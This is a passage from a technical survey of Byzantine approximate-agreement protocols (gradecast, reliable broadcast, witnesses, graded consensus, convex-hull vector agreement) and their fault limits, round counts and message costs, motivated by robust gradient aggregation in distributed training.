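Two honest nodes can receive any two neighbouring lists in the same round, because the lists differ in only one entry and the Byzantine node can send 0 to one node and 1 to the other. The other four entries are the honest values, which include both a 0 and a 1, so the spread before the round is 1. For at least one neighbouring pair, the two nodes are at least 1/3 apart after the round.

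For general n and f, the first list has f ones, and each step changes f more zeros into ones. After c steps, at most f zeros are left and the result must be 1, so some step changes the result by at least 1/c. The proof also covers nodes that use different rules, because the rules can alternate along the chain. Dolev and colleagues had used a slower rule in an earlier version of the algorithm, and found the faster one only after this bound suggested room for improvement.

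### Protocols that remember who lied

The chain argument applies to rules that use only the current round's values. The attacks above work only if the Byzantine nodes keep sending different values to different nodes, and nodes could detect this by comparing what they had received. Dolev and colleagues left open how much such detection would help. Repeated averaging shrank the spread by a factor of roughly (f/n)^R over R rounds, while their best lower bound for arbitrary protocols was roughly (f/(nR))^R.

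Alan Fekete showed in 1986 that the lower bound was close to the truth. In his algorithm for Byzantine faults, nodes pass on everything they have heard and use it to identify liars. It requires n > 4f, and the number of messages grows as n^R. Ben-Or and colleagues later achieved a similar rate with n > 3f and on the order of n³ messages per iteration. They used a three-round procedure called gradecast, or graded broadcast:

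1. The sender sends its value to all nodes.
2. Every node passes on the value it received.
3. A node that has received the same value from at least n − f nodes passes that value on again.

Each node then assigns a grade to the value it received most often in round 3. The grade is 2 if at least n − f nodes sent it, 1 if at least f + 1 did, and 0 otherwise, in which case the node accepts nothing. If the sender is honest, every honest node accepts its value with grade 2. No two honest nodes can pass on different values in round 3, because any two groups of n − f nodes share an honest node. A Byzantine sender can therefore no longer make one honest node accept 0 and another accept 100.

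A Byzantine sender can at most make some honest nodes accept a value while others accept nothing. Two honest nodes' grades never differ by more than 1, so when this happens, no honest node has given a grade of 2. All honest nodes then know that the sender is Byzantine and ignore it for the rest of the run. Each Byzantine node can therefore cause a difference between honest lists only once.

In each iteration, nodes gradecast their current values, fill in a default where they accepted nothing, and take the trimmed mean. If k Byzantine nodes are exposed in an iteration, the honest lists differ in at most k entries and the contraction factor is at most k/(n − 2f). If none is exposed, the lists are identical and the spread drops to zero. Because there are only f Byzantine nodes, at most f iterations can expose one, so agreement is exact after f + 1 iterations. Fekete's algorithms also reach exact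 agreement if they run for f + 1 rounds, without the threefold overhead.

Attackers who want to delay agreement for R iterations do best by spreading their exposures evenly, with about f/R in each. The spread is then at most

D × (f / (R(n − 2f)))^R.

Since R also appears in the denominator, the average contraction per iteration improves as the run gets longer, whereas in the 1986 algorithm it stays at 1/c.

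Fekete's lower bound covers every deterministic protocol, however much its nodes remember. Fuchs, Ghinea and colleagues (2025), in *Round and Resilience-Optimal Approximate Agreement on Trees and Block Graphs*, explain that the proof extends the chain argument from single lists to views, where a view is everything a node has received over R rounds. Choose whole numbers f₁, …, f_R that add up to at most f. Roughly speaking, f_i is the number of Byzantine nodes that first misbehave in round i. There is then a chain of at most (n + f)^R / (f₁ × … × f_R) views. The first view forces one output and the last forces another at distance D, while any two neighbouring views can occur at two honest nodes in the same run. In some run, two honest outputs are therefore at least

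D × (f₁ × … × f_R) / (n + f)^R

apart. With equal shares, this is D × (f / (R(n + f)))^R. Both Fuchs and colleagues and Ghinea and Liu-Zhang give this second formula without a limit on R, but it can hold only up to R = f. With f + 1 rounds, at least one of the whole numbers has to be zero and the bound disappears, as it must if exact agreement is possible by then.

Fuchs and colleagues note that the proof requires only the textbook validity rule for exact consensus, not the full range condition, so adopting that weaker rule would not avoid the bound. Limiting faults to crashes would not help much either, because a bound of the same form still holds, with f/(2n + 3f) in place of f/(n + f).

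For large D/ε and sufficiently large f, protocols with memory need on the order of log(D/ε) / log log(D/ε) rounds, compared with log(D/ε) for the 1986 algorithm. At ordinary precision, gradecast's three rounds per iteration outweigh this gain. For n = 100, f = 33 and D/ε = 1000, the formula for k exposures, with the 33 Byzantine nodes split as evenly as possible, shows that five iterations are enough, or 15 rounds. The 1986 algorithm takes 10. Fuchs and colleagues' general guarantee for the gradecast protocol, which includes the time needed to detect agreement and stop, is 24 rounds here. At D/ε = 10¹⁰, gradecast is faster than the 1986 algorithm, with 30 rounds compared with 34, but exact consensus also takes 34.

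Gradecast also lets a node stop soon after it receives n − f values of grade 2 within ε of one another, so a huge false value in the first round no longer delays the end. With digital signatures, a version described by Ghinea and Liu-Zhang works for n > 2f, the same fault limit as for exact consensus. If a node in this version has accepted n − f + k values, at most k of them are false. The node drops the k smallest and k largest values and moves to the midpoint of the remaining range, which at least halves the spread of honest values in each iteration.

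### Round counts compared with exact consensus

The table below compares worst-case round counts for D/ε = 1000, calculated from the formulas above. If the nodes know D, the 1986 algorithm needs the smallest R for which c^R ≥ 1000. For exact consensus, nodes take the trimmed mean of a shared list after f + 1 rounds, so both methods keep the output in the honest range. The last column gives the fewest rounds that Fekete's lower bound allows for any deterministic protocol.

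| n | f | c | 1986 algorithm | Exact consensus | Fekete's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| 100 | 33 | 2 | 10 | 34 | 3 |

For c = 8, three rounds shrink the spread only 512-fold, while four shrink it 4096-fold. For c = 2, ten rounds shrink it 1024-fold. In the last column, two rounds with n = 100 and f = 10 can leave a spread of D × (5 × 5)/110² = D/484, which is still too large.

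With one Byzantine node, exact consensus is faster, and no deterministic protocol could beat it at this precision. With f = 10, approximate agreement takes about a third as long as exact consensus and is within one round of the minimum. With f = 33, it is more than three times as fast, but its 10 rounds are well above the lower bound of 3. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang list as an open question whether better protocols or better bounds could narrow such gaps.

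Exact consensus is faster whenever f + 1 is less than the number of rounds that approximate agreement needs. When Byzantine nodes make up between a quarter and a third of the group, c = 2, and at D/ε = 1000 exact consensus is faster up to f = 8. The two tie at f = 9. When the Byzantine share is about a tenth, c = 8, and they tie at f = 3 at the same D/ε. Requiring higher precision favors exact consensus. With c = 2 and D/ε = 10, approximate agreement takes only 4 rounds, so exact consensus is faster only for f = 1 or 2. At D/ε = 10⁶, approximate agreement takes 20 rounds, and exact consensus is faster up to f = 18.

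The advantage of approximate agreement grows with group size, because c depends almost entirely on the ratio of n to f. A group of 1,000 nodes with f = 333 still needs 10 rounds to shrink the spread a thousandfold, whereas deterministic exact consensus needs 334 in the worst case. The randomised exact protocols described earlier take an expected 10 or 16 rounds for any f, so they may be nearly as fast on average. But to agree on a whole list of inputs, nodes have to wait for the slowest of n runs of the protocol.

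The f + 1 figure is also a worst case. If only b nodes are actually faulty, the exact protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues finishes within 3 × min(b + 2, f + 1) rounds. With n = 100 and f = 33, that is 6 rounds if no node is faulty and 9 if one is. The 1986 algorithm cannot finish early in this way. If every node is honest, all nodes hold the same value after one round, but they cannot detect this and continue to round 10. *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026) presents a deterministic exact protocol for n > 2f whose number of rounds also grows with b instead of f, and whose communication on long inputs is close to the minimum. Its bounds omit constant factors, so they do not give a round count to compare with the 10.

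Training requires repeated agreement, which favours exact consensus more than the table suggests. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that nodes can complete m exact agreements in 3f + 6m rounds if they start each one together and keep their list of nodes exposed as faulty from one agreement to the next. For f = 33 and 1,000 training steps, this comes to 6,099 rounds, or about 6.1 per step. With c = 2, the 1986 algorithm would take 10 rounds per step at D/ε = 1000 and 4 at D/ε = 10.

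The exact protocol outputs the most common value, which makes little sense when the gradients all differ. Nodes can output the trimmed mean instead, because they all hold the same list of values after an iteration that detects no new faulty node. This keeps the output within the range of the honest nodes' values and does not change the number of rounds.

Gradecast saves rounds but requires much more traffic. With 100 nodes, one gradecast iteration sends about two million values, compared with 9,900 for a round of the 1986 algorithm. Two iterations, the usual number per training step, require about 40 times as much traffic as ten rounds of simple averaging. If an honest machine missed a single deadline, the others would also ignore it for the rest of the training run, whereas under the 1986 algorithm it could rejoin in the next round.

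## Approximate agreement when messages can be delayed without limit

In an asynchronous network, a node has to proceed after receiving n − f messages. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol for exact consensus can guarantee termination in such a network. Approximate agreement is still possible because a missing message changes only one entry in a node's list of values, which moves its average by a limited amount. If any two honest nodes' lists overlap enough, the honest values move closer together.

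### Waiting for n − f values

Dolev and colleagues adapted their 1986 algorithm to asynchronous networks with few changes. In each round, an honest node

1. labels its current value with the round number and sends it to all nodes, including itself;
2. waits until it has n − f values with that label, and fills in no defaults;
3. drops the f smallest and the f largest, which leaves n − 3f survivors;
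4. keeps the smallest survivor and every 2f-th one after it;
5. averages the values it kept.

The number of values kept is

c = ⌊(n − 3f − 1)/(2f)⌋ + 1,

and each round divides the honest spread by at least c.

With n = 6 and f = 1, c = 2. Honest nodes A to E hold 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Messages between A and E are slow, and the Byzantine node sends −100 to A and 100 to E. A receives −100, 0, 2, 4 and 6, trims them to 0, 2 and 4, and averages 0 and 4 to get 2. E receives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 100, trims them to 4, 6 and 8, and averages 4 and 8 to get 6. The gap between A and E falls from 8 to 4.

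In the synchronous proof, the picks were f apart because two honest nodes' lists could differ in at most f entries. When messages can be delayed without limit, the lists can differ in up to 2f entries. Of the n − f values node P holds, up to f may be false, and up to f more may come from honest nodes that another node Q has not yet heard from. With picks 2f apart, the rest of the proof is unchanged.

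The spread shrinks only if each node picks at least two values, which requires at least 2f + 1 values to be left after trimming. Because f messages may never arrive and trimming removes 2f values, each node has n − 3f values left, so n must be at least 5f + 1.

With n = 5 and f = 1, the algorithm can fail to converge. Suppose A and D hold 1, B and C hold 0, and E is Byzantine. E sends 1 to A and D but 0 to B and C. Messages from B to A and D are slow, as are those from D to B and C.

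| Nodes | Values received | Survivors | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

No value has moved, and the same thing can happen in every later round.

Deciding when to stop is also harder than in a synchronous network, because the first n − f inputs a node receives may not include all the honest ones. Dolev and colleagues added an initial exchange in which each node collects n − f inputs, drops the 2f smallest and 2f largest, and starts from the average of the rest. Since two honest nodes' lists differ in at most 2f entries, every honest starting value lies within the range of inputs that each honest node received. Each node can therefore calculate from its own list how many rounds are enough, although a huge false input can still prolong the run.

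### The limit of simple rounds

A better averaging rule would not have helped the five nodes. Attiya, Flam and Welch (2025), in *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience*, studied protocols that use canonical rounds, in which a node sends a message to all nodes, waits for any n − f messages from the current round, and then moves on regardless of their content. When n ≤ 5f, no such protocol can guarantee approximate agreement within a fixed number of rounds, or even a fixed expected number, even if messages include everything their senders have seen so far and nodes make random choices.

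The proof replaces each of the five nodes in the example with a group of f nodes.

- To B and C, everything looks as if A were Byzantine, all the others held 0, and D were merely slow. In that case, validity would require the output 0.
- To A and D, everything looks as if C were Byzantine, all the others held 1, and B were merely slow. In that case, validity would require the output 1.
- E keeps up both appearances by sending each side the messages that an honest E would have sent in that side's version of events.

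The slow messages can stay in transit for any number of rounds K, so a protocol that always finished by round K would output both 0 and 1. If nodes discard messages that arrive after their round has ended, a one-round delay is enough to lose them permanently, and no protocol of this form works. In training, there is a reason to discard late messages, because old gradients go stale, but doing so with canonical rounds requires n > 5f.

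The theorem is about the number of rounds, which can be very different from the time taken. While one message is in transit, the other nodes can complete many nearly empty rounds. Attiya and colleagues describe a protocol that finishes within a constant number of message delays but may take any number of canonical rounds. To tolerate more faults in bounded time, nodes have to wait for messages with particular content.

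For n > 5f, canonical rounds leave little room to improve on the 1986 algorithm. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang cite a lower bound by Fekete, which holds even if faulty nodes only fail to send some messages. After R rounds, two honest outputs can still be at least

D / ⌈(n − f)/f⌉^R

apart. For n = 100, f = 10 and D/ε = 1000, this means at least 4 rounds, and the 1986 algorithm takes 5. In synchronous networks, remembering who lied made convergence faster as the run went on. In canonical asynchronous rounds, it can save at most a constant factor. Whether the bound also applies to other asynchronous protocols is an open question.

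### Reliable broadcast

The attack on the five nodes works only if E can send 0 to some nodes and 1 to others. Gabriel Bracha's reliable broadcast, from the 1980s, prevents this for n > 3f:

1. The sender sends its value v to all nodes.
2. A node that receives v from the sender sends "echo v" to all nodes. Each honest node echoes only one value per broadcast.
3. A node sends "ready v" to all nodes once it has more than (n + f)/2 echoes of v, or f + 1 ready messages for v. If it has not echoed anything yet, it also echoes v.
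4. A node accepts v once it has 2f + 1 ready messages for v.

Any two groups of more than (n + f)/2 nodes share more than f nodes, so at least one shared node is honest. That node echoes only one value, so two different values cannot both get enough echoes, and honest nodes therefore never send ready messages for different values.

If one honest node accepts v, at least f + 1 of the ready messages it received came from honest nodes, and these messages eventually reach everyone. Every honest node then sends "ready v" too, so every honest node accepts v. Therefore, either all honest nodes accept the same value from a sender, or none of them accepts anything. Unlike in gradecast, there is no deadline by which they know which of the two will happen.

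Abraham, Amit and Dolev (2005), in *Optimal Resilience Asynchronous Approximate Agreement*, showed that reliably broadcasting every value is enough to reach approximate agreement when n > 4f. Each node waits until it has accepted n − f values, drops the f smallest and f largest, and moves to the midpoint of the remaining range. Any two honest nodes now share at least n − 2f ≥ 2f + 1 entries. In the five-node example, E has to settle on one value, say 1. B and C then hold 0, 0, 1, 1 and move to 0.5, while A and D stay at 1, which halves the spread.

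### Waiting for witnesses

With n = 4 and f = 1, reliable broadcast alone does not guarantee convergence. Suppose the four nodes broadcast 0, 0, 1 and 1, and each waits for three values and keeps the middle one. If the nodes holding 0 accept 0, 0, 1 and the nodes holding 1 accept 0, 1, 1, every node keeps its own value. Message delays alone can cause this, even if the Byzantine node doesn't lie.

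Abraham and colleagues solved this with the witness technique, which makes nodes wait until their lists overlap more. In each iteration, an honest node

1. reliably broadcasts its current value;
2. reports to all nodes, in order, which values it has accepted;
3. counts another node as a witness once it has itself accepted the first n − f values which that node reported;
4. waits for n − f witnesses, then trims all the values it has accepted and moves to the midpoint, as before.

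Any two honest nodes with n − f witnesses each have at least n − 2f witnesses in common. This is more than f, so at least one shared witness is honest, and both nodes have accepted that witness's first n − f values. In the four-node example, any two honest nodes must therefore share three values, so one can no longer settle on 0, 0, 1 while the other settles on 0, 1, 1.

This overlap halves the spread. Let the honest values run from a to b, and let x be the median of the values that two honest nodes share. The nodes share at least 2f + 1 values, so x remains within both trimmed ranges after each node drops f values from each end. Both ranges also lie between a and b, so each node's midpoint is between (a + x)/2 and (x + b)/2. The two midpoints therefore differ by at most (b − a)/2.

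The wait for witnesses always ends if every honest node eventually accepts whatever another honest node has accepted. Bracha's broadcast guarantees this, but the simpler single-echo broadcast used by Abraham and colleagues does not. With n = 4, a Byzantine sender can get two honest nodes to accept a value while the third, having echoed a different value, never receives enough echoes to accept it. The witness technique needs Bracha's broadcast or another with the same guarantee. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang add that with Bracha's broadcast, nodes that have finished must keep taking part in old broadcasts so that slower nodes can finish too.

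The protocol takes about log₂(D/ε) iterations. False inputs cannot prolong it because it starts with the exchange of reports described earlier. Coan had already reached n > 3f in 1988 with a general method for converting protocols that tolerate crashes, but according to Ghinea and Liu-Zhang, the resulting protocol converges more slowly and has no rule for stopping.

### Gather

The witness technique guarantees only that each pair of honest nodes shares n − f values, and different pairs may share different ones. Gather, which goes back to Canetti and Rabin (1993), guarantees a common core, a single set of n − f values that every honest node has in its output. Attiya and colleagues describe a version for n > 3f:

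1. Each node reliably broadcasts its input and waits until it has accepted n − f values.
2. It sends the list of these values to all nodes. It approves another node's list once it has itself accepted every value on it. After approving n − f lists, it merges them.
3. It sends the merged list to all nodes, waits until it has approved n − f merged lists in the same way, and outputs everything they contain.

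To see why a common core exists, suppose exactly f nodes are Byzantine. In step 2, each of the n − f honest nodes merges at least n − 2f lists from honest nodes. The average honest list is therefore in at least n − 2f honest merged lists. Since n − 2f is more than f, at least one honest list, S, is in f + 1 or more of them. In step 3, a node misses at most f of the n merged lists, so it receives at least one that contains S. Every honest output therefore includes all n − f values in S.

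Merging once is not always enough, and Attiya and colleagues give a counterexample with n = 7 and f = 2. In *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls*, Melnyk (2026) uses Gather for asynchronous agreement on vectors and notes that the core may also contain up to f Byzantine values. For single numbers, sharing values in pairs is enough.

With Bracha's broadcast, Gather takes at most 7 times the longest message delay. By the same reasoning, an iteration of the witness technique takes at most 5 times that delay, because it has one fewer exchange.

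Both methods require many messages. One reliable broadcast takes up to n² echoes and n² ready messages, and all n nodes broadcast in every iteration, for a total of order n³. With 100 nodes, the broadcasts take about two million messages per iteration, and the witness technique adds about a million short reports. A round of the 1986 algorithm takes 9,900 messages with the same number of nodes.

### Voting instead of broadcasting

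*Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer, 2024) reduces the number of messages per iteration to order n² while keeping the fault limit at n > 3f. The nodes repeatedly vote on which half of an interval to continue in, without using reliable broadcast. Each vote takes only a few exchanges between all nodes because they don't have to agree on who voted for what.

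The votes use graded consensus. In k-graded consensus, each node has an input and outputs either a value with a grade from 1 to k, or a blank with grade 0. The protocol must meet three conditions:

- Any two honest nodes' grades differ by at most 1, and if both grades are at least 1, their values are the same.
- Every value that an honest node outputs is some honest node's input.
- If all honest inputs are the same, every honest node outputs that value with grade k.

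For a vote between left and right with k = 2, the possible outputs form a line:

left 2 – left 1 – blank – right 1 – right 2

In graded consensus, all honest nodes end up at the same position or at two neighbouring ones. It is therefore a form of approximate agreement, and deterministic protocols can achieve it in an asynchronous network.

For two-way votes, running the following exchange twice is enough. It works whenever the honest inputs include at most two different values.

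1. Each node sends an echo of its input to all nodes.
2. A node that has f + 1 echoes of a value echoes it too, if it has not already done so. If this threshold is reached for two values, the node outputs both.
3. A node proposes the first value for which it has 2f + 1 echoes.
4. A node that has n − f proposals for the same value outputs that value alone, unless it has already output both.

Two honest nodes cannot output different single values, because any two groups of n − f proposers share an honest node, and each honest node proposes only one value. In the first run, the inputs are left and right, and a node that outputs both treats the result as a blank. Nodes use these results as inputs to the second run. A node that outputs only left in the second run gives left grade 2, one that outputs left and blank gives left grade 1, and one that outputs only blank has grade 0. The two runs take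 6 rounds and at most 6n² messages.

### Binary search with graded votes

Suppose all inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 8, and the outputs must be at most 1 apart. The nodes vote left if their value is at most 4, and right otherwise. What a node does next depends on its grade:

- With grade 2, it continues in the winning half. It keeps its value if that lies in this half, and otherwise moves to 4.
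- With grade 1, it continues in the winning half and moves to 4.
- With a blank, it outputs 4 and continues only to help the others.

Nodes move to 4 only if the honest votes differed, in which case 4 lies within the honest range. If the honest grades are 2 and 1, all honest nodes continue in the same half. If they are 1 and 0, every honest node holds 4, and those still searching will also end at 4. Nodes with a blank can't determine which half the others chose, but they can still help because later votes label the options by whether they contain 4, so the correct vote is the same in either half.

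For example, suppose three honest nodes have inputs 1, 3 and 6. They vote left, left and right, and all three might get the result left, with grades 2, 1 and 1. They then hold 1, 4 and 4 and search from 0 to 4, which has midpoint 2. They vote left, right and right. If the first node gets a blank and the others get right with grade 1, all three end at 2, which lies between the honest inputs 1 and 6.

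Each vote halves the interval, so three votes reduce it from 8 to 1. To handle real numbers, each node multiplies its input by 2/ε, rounds it to a whole number and runs the search. It then moves the result by up to 1/2 towards its own scaled input, which corrects the result if rounding pushed it outside the honest range. The results are at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 apart, which is ε after scaling back.

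If the inputs have no known bound, the nodes first vote on the sign and then search for a suitable power of two. They run approximate agreement on the exponent to keep this search short. The whole protocol takes 6 log₂(M/ε + 1) rounds plus a term of order log log(M/ε), where M is the largest absolute value of any honest input.

The extra term is significant at ordinary precision. For M/ε = 1000, the main term is about 60 rounds, but the paper's bounds for the separate stages add up to 145. If the nodes know in advance that all inputs lie in an interval of length 1000ε, they can skip the earlier stages and finish in 60 rounds. Stopping safely takes a few more rounds in either case. The main term's factor of 6 comes from the graded consensus protocol. Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer note that it falls to 3 with a cryptographic setup, or to 2 for n > 5f.

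A more serious drawback is that the number of rounds depends on M instead of the honest spread D. If the honest inputs are all close to one million, with D = 1 and ε = 0.001, the main term is about 180 rounds, while the witness technique needs 10 iterations. The dependence on M matters less when the honest inputs include both positive and negative numbers, since M is then at most D. No known protocol for n > 3f combines order n² messages per round with order log(D/ε) rounds when D is unknown, even in synchronous networks.

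### Fault limits, rounds and messages

Suppose n = 100, D/ε = 1000, and the nodes know an interval of length D containing all the inputs. With up to 19 Byzantine nodes, the 1986 algorithm takes at most 10 rounds and 99,000 messages. With up to 33, the witness technique takes 10 iterations, or up to 50 message delays, and about 30 million messages. Graded consensus tolerates the same number of faults with at most 600,000 messages, but takes 60 rounds.

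The table gives the order of the total number of messages. The bounds for the first two protocols assume that the nodes know D.

| Protocol | Fault limit | Largest f for n = 100 | Rounds or iterations | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 algorithm (Dolev and colleagues) | n > 5f | 19 | log(D/ε) / log c rounds | n² log(D/ε) |
| Reliable broadcast alone (Abraham and colleagues) | n > 4f | 24 | log₂(D/ε) iterations | n³ log(D/ε) |
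| Reliable broadcast with witnesses (Abraham and colleagues) | n > 3f | 33 | log₂(D/ε) iterations | n⁴ + n³ log(D/ε) |
| Graded consensus (Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer) | n > 3f | 33 | 6 log₂(M/ε + 1) rounds, plus order log log(M/ε) | n² log(M/ε) |

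## Agreeing on vectors inside the convex hull of the honest inputs

Gradients are vectors, but the algorithms so far handle single numbers. They can be extended to vectors by running one copy for each coordinate. This works for n > 3f in any dimension d and keeps each coordinate of the output between the smallest and largest honest values for that coordinate. The output can still lie outside the convex hull of the honest inputs, and an attacker can use this to reverse a training step.

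### Why separate coordinates are not enough

Suppose a model has two parameters. Three honest nodes hold the gradients (4, −2), (−2, 4) and (1, 1), and a Byzantine node sends (−10, −10) to all of them. With n = 4 and f = 1, the 1986 algorithm takes the trimmed mean of each coordinate. The first coordinates are −10, −2, 1 and 4. Removing the lowest and highest leaves −2 and 1, whose mean is −0.5. The second coordinates are the same numbers in a different order, so every honest node ends up with (−0.5, −0.5).

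The honest nodes now agree perfectly on a point outside their convex hull. The coordinates of each honest gradient add up to 2, and the hull is the line segment from (4, −2) to (−2, 4). A gradient step with a small learning rate γ raises both parameters by 0.5γ and the loss of every honest node by about γ. A step based on any point in the hull would lower their average loss.

The same problem arises whenever the inputs have to satisfy a joint constraint. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example in which three honest nodes hold the probability vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Agreeing on each coordinate separately allows the output (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), whose entries add up to 1/2. The entries of any point in the convex hull of the inputs add up to 1.

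### The safe area

Suppose a node has received one vector from each of the n nodes. Up to f of the vectors are false, and the node does not know which. At least one group of n − f vectors is entirely honest, however, so a point that lies in the convex hull of every such group must lie in the hull of the honest vectors. These points form the safe area:

safe area = the intersection of the convex hulls of all subsets of n − f received vectors.

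For single numbers, the safe area is the interval from the (f + 1)-th smallest value to the (f + 1)-th largest, the range left after trimming. The example above has four groups of three vectors. The hull of the honest group is the segment from (4, −2) to (−2, 4). The other three hulls are triangles with a corner at (−10, −10). One contains the whole segment, one only the half from (4, −2) to (1, 1), and one only the other half. The safe area is therefore the single point (1, 1), which is also the honest average here.

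In an asynchronous network, a node may have only n − f vectors, and f of those may be false, so it has to intersect the convex hulls of all groups of n − 2f of them.

### Helly's theorem and the fault limits

A safe area is useful only if it contains at least one point. Helly's theorem gives a condition for this. If every d + 1 sets in a finite family of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then some point lies in all the sets.

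Each group of n − f vectors leaves out f of the n. Any d + 1 groups together leave out at most (d + 1)f vectors, so if n > (d + 1)f, at least one vector belongs to all of them. Their hulls share that vector, and by Helly's theorem all the hulls share a point. In an asynchronous network, the same argument starts from n − f vectors and requires n − f > (d + 1)f, or n > (d + 2)f. Agreement without signatures also needs n > 3f, so the fault limits are

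- n > max(3, d + 1) × f in a synchronous network;
- n > max(3, d + 2) × f in an asynchronous network.

Vaidya and Garg derived these limits in 2013 for exact agreement in synchronous systems and approximate agreement in asynchronous systems. Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy independently obtained similar results for approximate agreement the same year.

No protocol can do better. Suppose f = 1 and four honest nodes have inputs at the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Node A knows that its own input is honest, but any one of the other three nodes could be a Byzantine node that follows the protocol with a made-up input. For each of those nodes, A's output must therefore lie in the convex hull of the three inputs that remain when that node is excluded. These hulls are the three faces that meet at A's corner, and that corner is the only point they share, so A must output its own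 input. The same argument applies to the other three nodes, so the nodes end up as far apart as they began.

The same construction works for d + 1 nodes in d dimensions. For larger f, each of these nodes can simulate f others. For the asynchronous limit, Vaidya and Garg add one more node that stays silent until the others have finished. The others cannot wait for it because it may have crashed, but it may also be honest but slow while one of them is Byzantine.

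With one Byzantine node and a billion parameters, a synchronous group needs at least 1,000,000,002 nodes, and an asynchronous group needs one more. A synchronous group of 100 nodes can handle vectors of up to 98 coordinates if one node is Byzantine, 8 coordinates if ten are, and 2 coordinates if 33 are. In an asynchronous group, each of these coordinate limits is one lower.

Beyond these limits, the safe area is usually empty. If n is at most d + 1, a noisy gradient is almost never a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. The hulls of different groups then intersect only in the hull of the vectors that belong to all the groups. Since every vector is missing from some group, the safe area is empty.

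These limits apply when nodes use broadcast protocols to make their lists overlap as much as possible. Vaidya and Garg showed that if each round consists of a single exchange, the limits become n > (d + 2)f in a synchronous network and n > (d + 4)f in an asynchronous one. For d = 1, these are the limits of the two 1986 algorithms, n > 3f and n > 5f.

### Exact agreement has the same limit

The dependence on d comes from convex validity and would remain if the nodes had to agree exactly. Vaidya and Garg's synchronous protocol for exact agreement uses the standard method of broadcasting every input and applying one fixed rule to the shared list, in this case a rule that picks a point in the safe area. It works whenever n > max(3, d + 1)f, the same condition as in the approximate case. Giving up convex validity removes the dependence on d, since the coordinate-by-coordinate algorithm needs only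 n > 3f in any dimension.

With signatures, the synchronous limit for exact convex agreement is n > (d + 1)f, as Dufay and colleagues note. For single numbers, this is lower than the limit without signatures, but for vectors of two or more dimensions it is the same.

Dufay and colleagues' committee-based protocol also works for convex hulls in d dimensions. It avoids sending every L-bit vector to every node, which would take n²L bits. For long inputs, it reaches exact agreement with on the order of L × n^(1+o(1)) bits, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. This is close to the minimum, which is of order nL. The fault limit is slightly stricter than n > (d + 1)f if the nodes know the length of the honest inputs in advance, and slightly stricter than n > (d + 2)f otherwise.

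The extra o(1) in the exponent arises because the numbers gain digits during the calculations. The point where two lines cross can need more digits than the points that define the lines, and the same is true of points in a safe area. Dufay and colleagues prove that one safe-area calculation can be done without increasing the number of digits in the vectors by more than a factor of 4d². They divide the number of committees by log log n at each stage to keep the number of successive calculations small.

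For 100 nodes in the plane, with logarithms to base 2, this takes four stages, which reduce the 100 committees to 36, 13, 4 and then 1. Four lengthenings by a factor of 16 give a total factor of 65,536, while avoiding the n² term saves a factor of at most 100. The bound therefore guarantees a saving only for much larger groups. It also treats d as a constant, but the factor 4d², which is 16 in the plane, is 4 × 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion parameters.

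### Choosing a point in the safe area

Approximate protocols repeatedly exchange vectors, compute the safe area, and move to a point inside it. Any fixed rule for choosing the point leads to convergence, but the speed depends heavily on the rule.

Mendes and Herlihy's rule works on one coordinate per round. A node finds the range of its safe area in that coordinate and moves to a point in the safe area at the middle of the range. Any two honest nodes' safe areas overlap, so the honest spread in that coordinate at least halves, as with single numbers. The spread in the other coordinates cannot grow, but it may not shrink. Halving the spread in every coordinate once takes d rounds, which gives an average contraction factor of 2^(−1/d) per round, or 0.933 for d = 10.

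Vaidya and Garg's rule does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes. A node picks one point in the safe area of each group of n − f vectors it has received, then averages these points. Later papers usually quote a contraction factor of 1 − 1/n for this rule, but Függer and Nowak (2018), in *Fast Multidimensional Asymptotic and Approximate Consensus*, point out that this figure assumes no faults. With Byzantine nodes, Vaidya and Garg's own proof gives 1 − 1/n² (0.9999 for 100 nodes), and only if each node limits itself to the groups reported by its witnesses.

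Függer and Nowak found the first rule whose contraction factor depends on neither n nor d. In their MidExtremes algorithm, a node moves to the midpoint of the two points in its safe area that are farthest apart. Each round multiplies the largest distance between two honest vectors by at most √(7/8), or about 0.935.

To prove this, let node P choose the midpoint m of points a and b, which are a distance s apart, and let node Q choose the midpoint m′ of points a′ and b′, which are a distance s′ apart.

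1. The two safe areas share some point x. No point of P's safe area is farther than s from a or b, and no point of Q's is farther than s′ from a′ or b′. Going by way of x, the distance from a or b to a′ or b′ is at most s + s′.
2. Let g be the largest distance between any two of the four points. It is at most s + s′, and it is also at most D, the honest spread, because all four points lie in the honest hull.
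3. For any point z, ‖m − z‖² = ½‖a − z‖² + ½‖b − z‖² − ¼s². Setting z to a′ and then to b′ shows that m is at most √(g² − s²/4) from each of them.
4. Applying the same formula to m′, with z = m, gives ‖m − m′‖² ≤ g² − (s² + s′²)/4. Since s + s′ is at least g, s² + s′² is at least g²/2, so the right-hand side is at most (7/8)g².

### BallMidpoint

In September 2026, Melnyk improved the factor to 1/√2, or about 0.707, with a rule called BallMidpoint. Each node finds the smallest ball that encloses its safe area and moves to the centre of that ball. The centre always lies inside the safe area, because otherwise a hyperplane would separate it from the safe area, and a smaller ball could enclose the part of the original ball on the safe area's side.

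MidExtremes relies on every two safe areas intersecting, while Melnyk's proof needs a single point shared by all honest nodes' safe areas. In a synchronous network, a two-exchange broadcast guarantees such a point. Each node sends its vector, then forwards the vectors it received, and accepts any vector that at least n − f nodes have forwarded. Honest nodes accept every honest vector, and no two of them can accept different vectors from the same sender.

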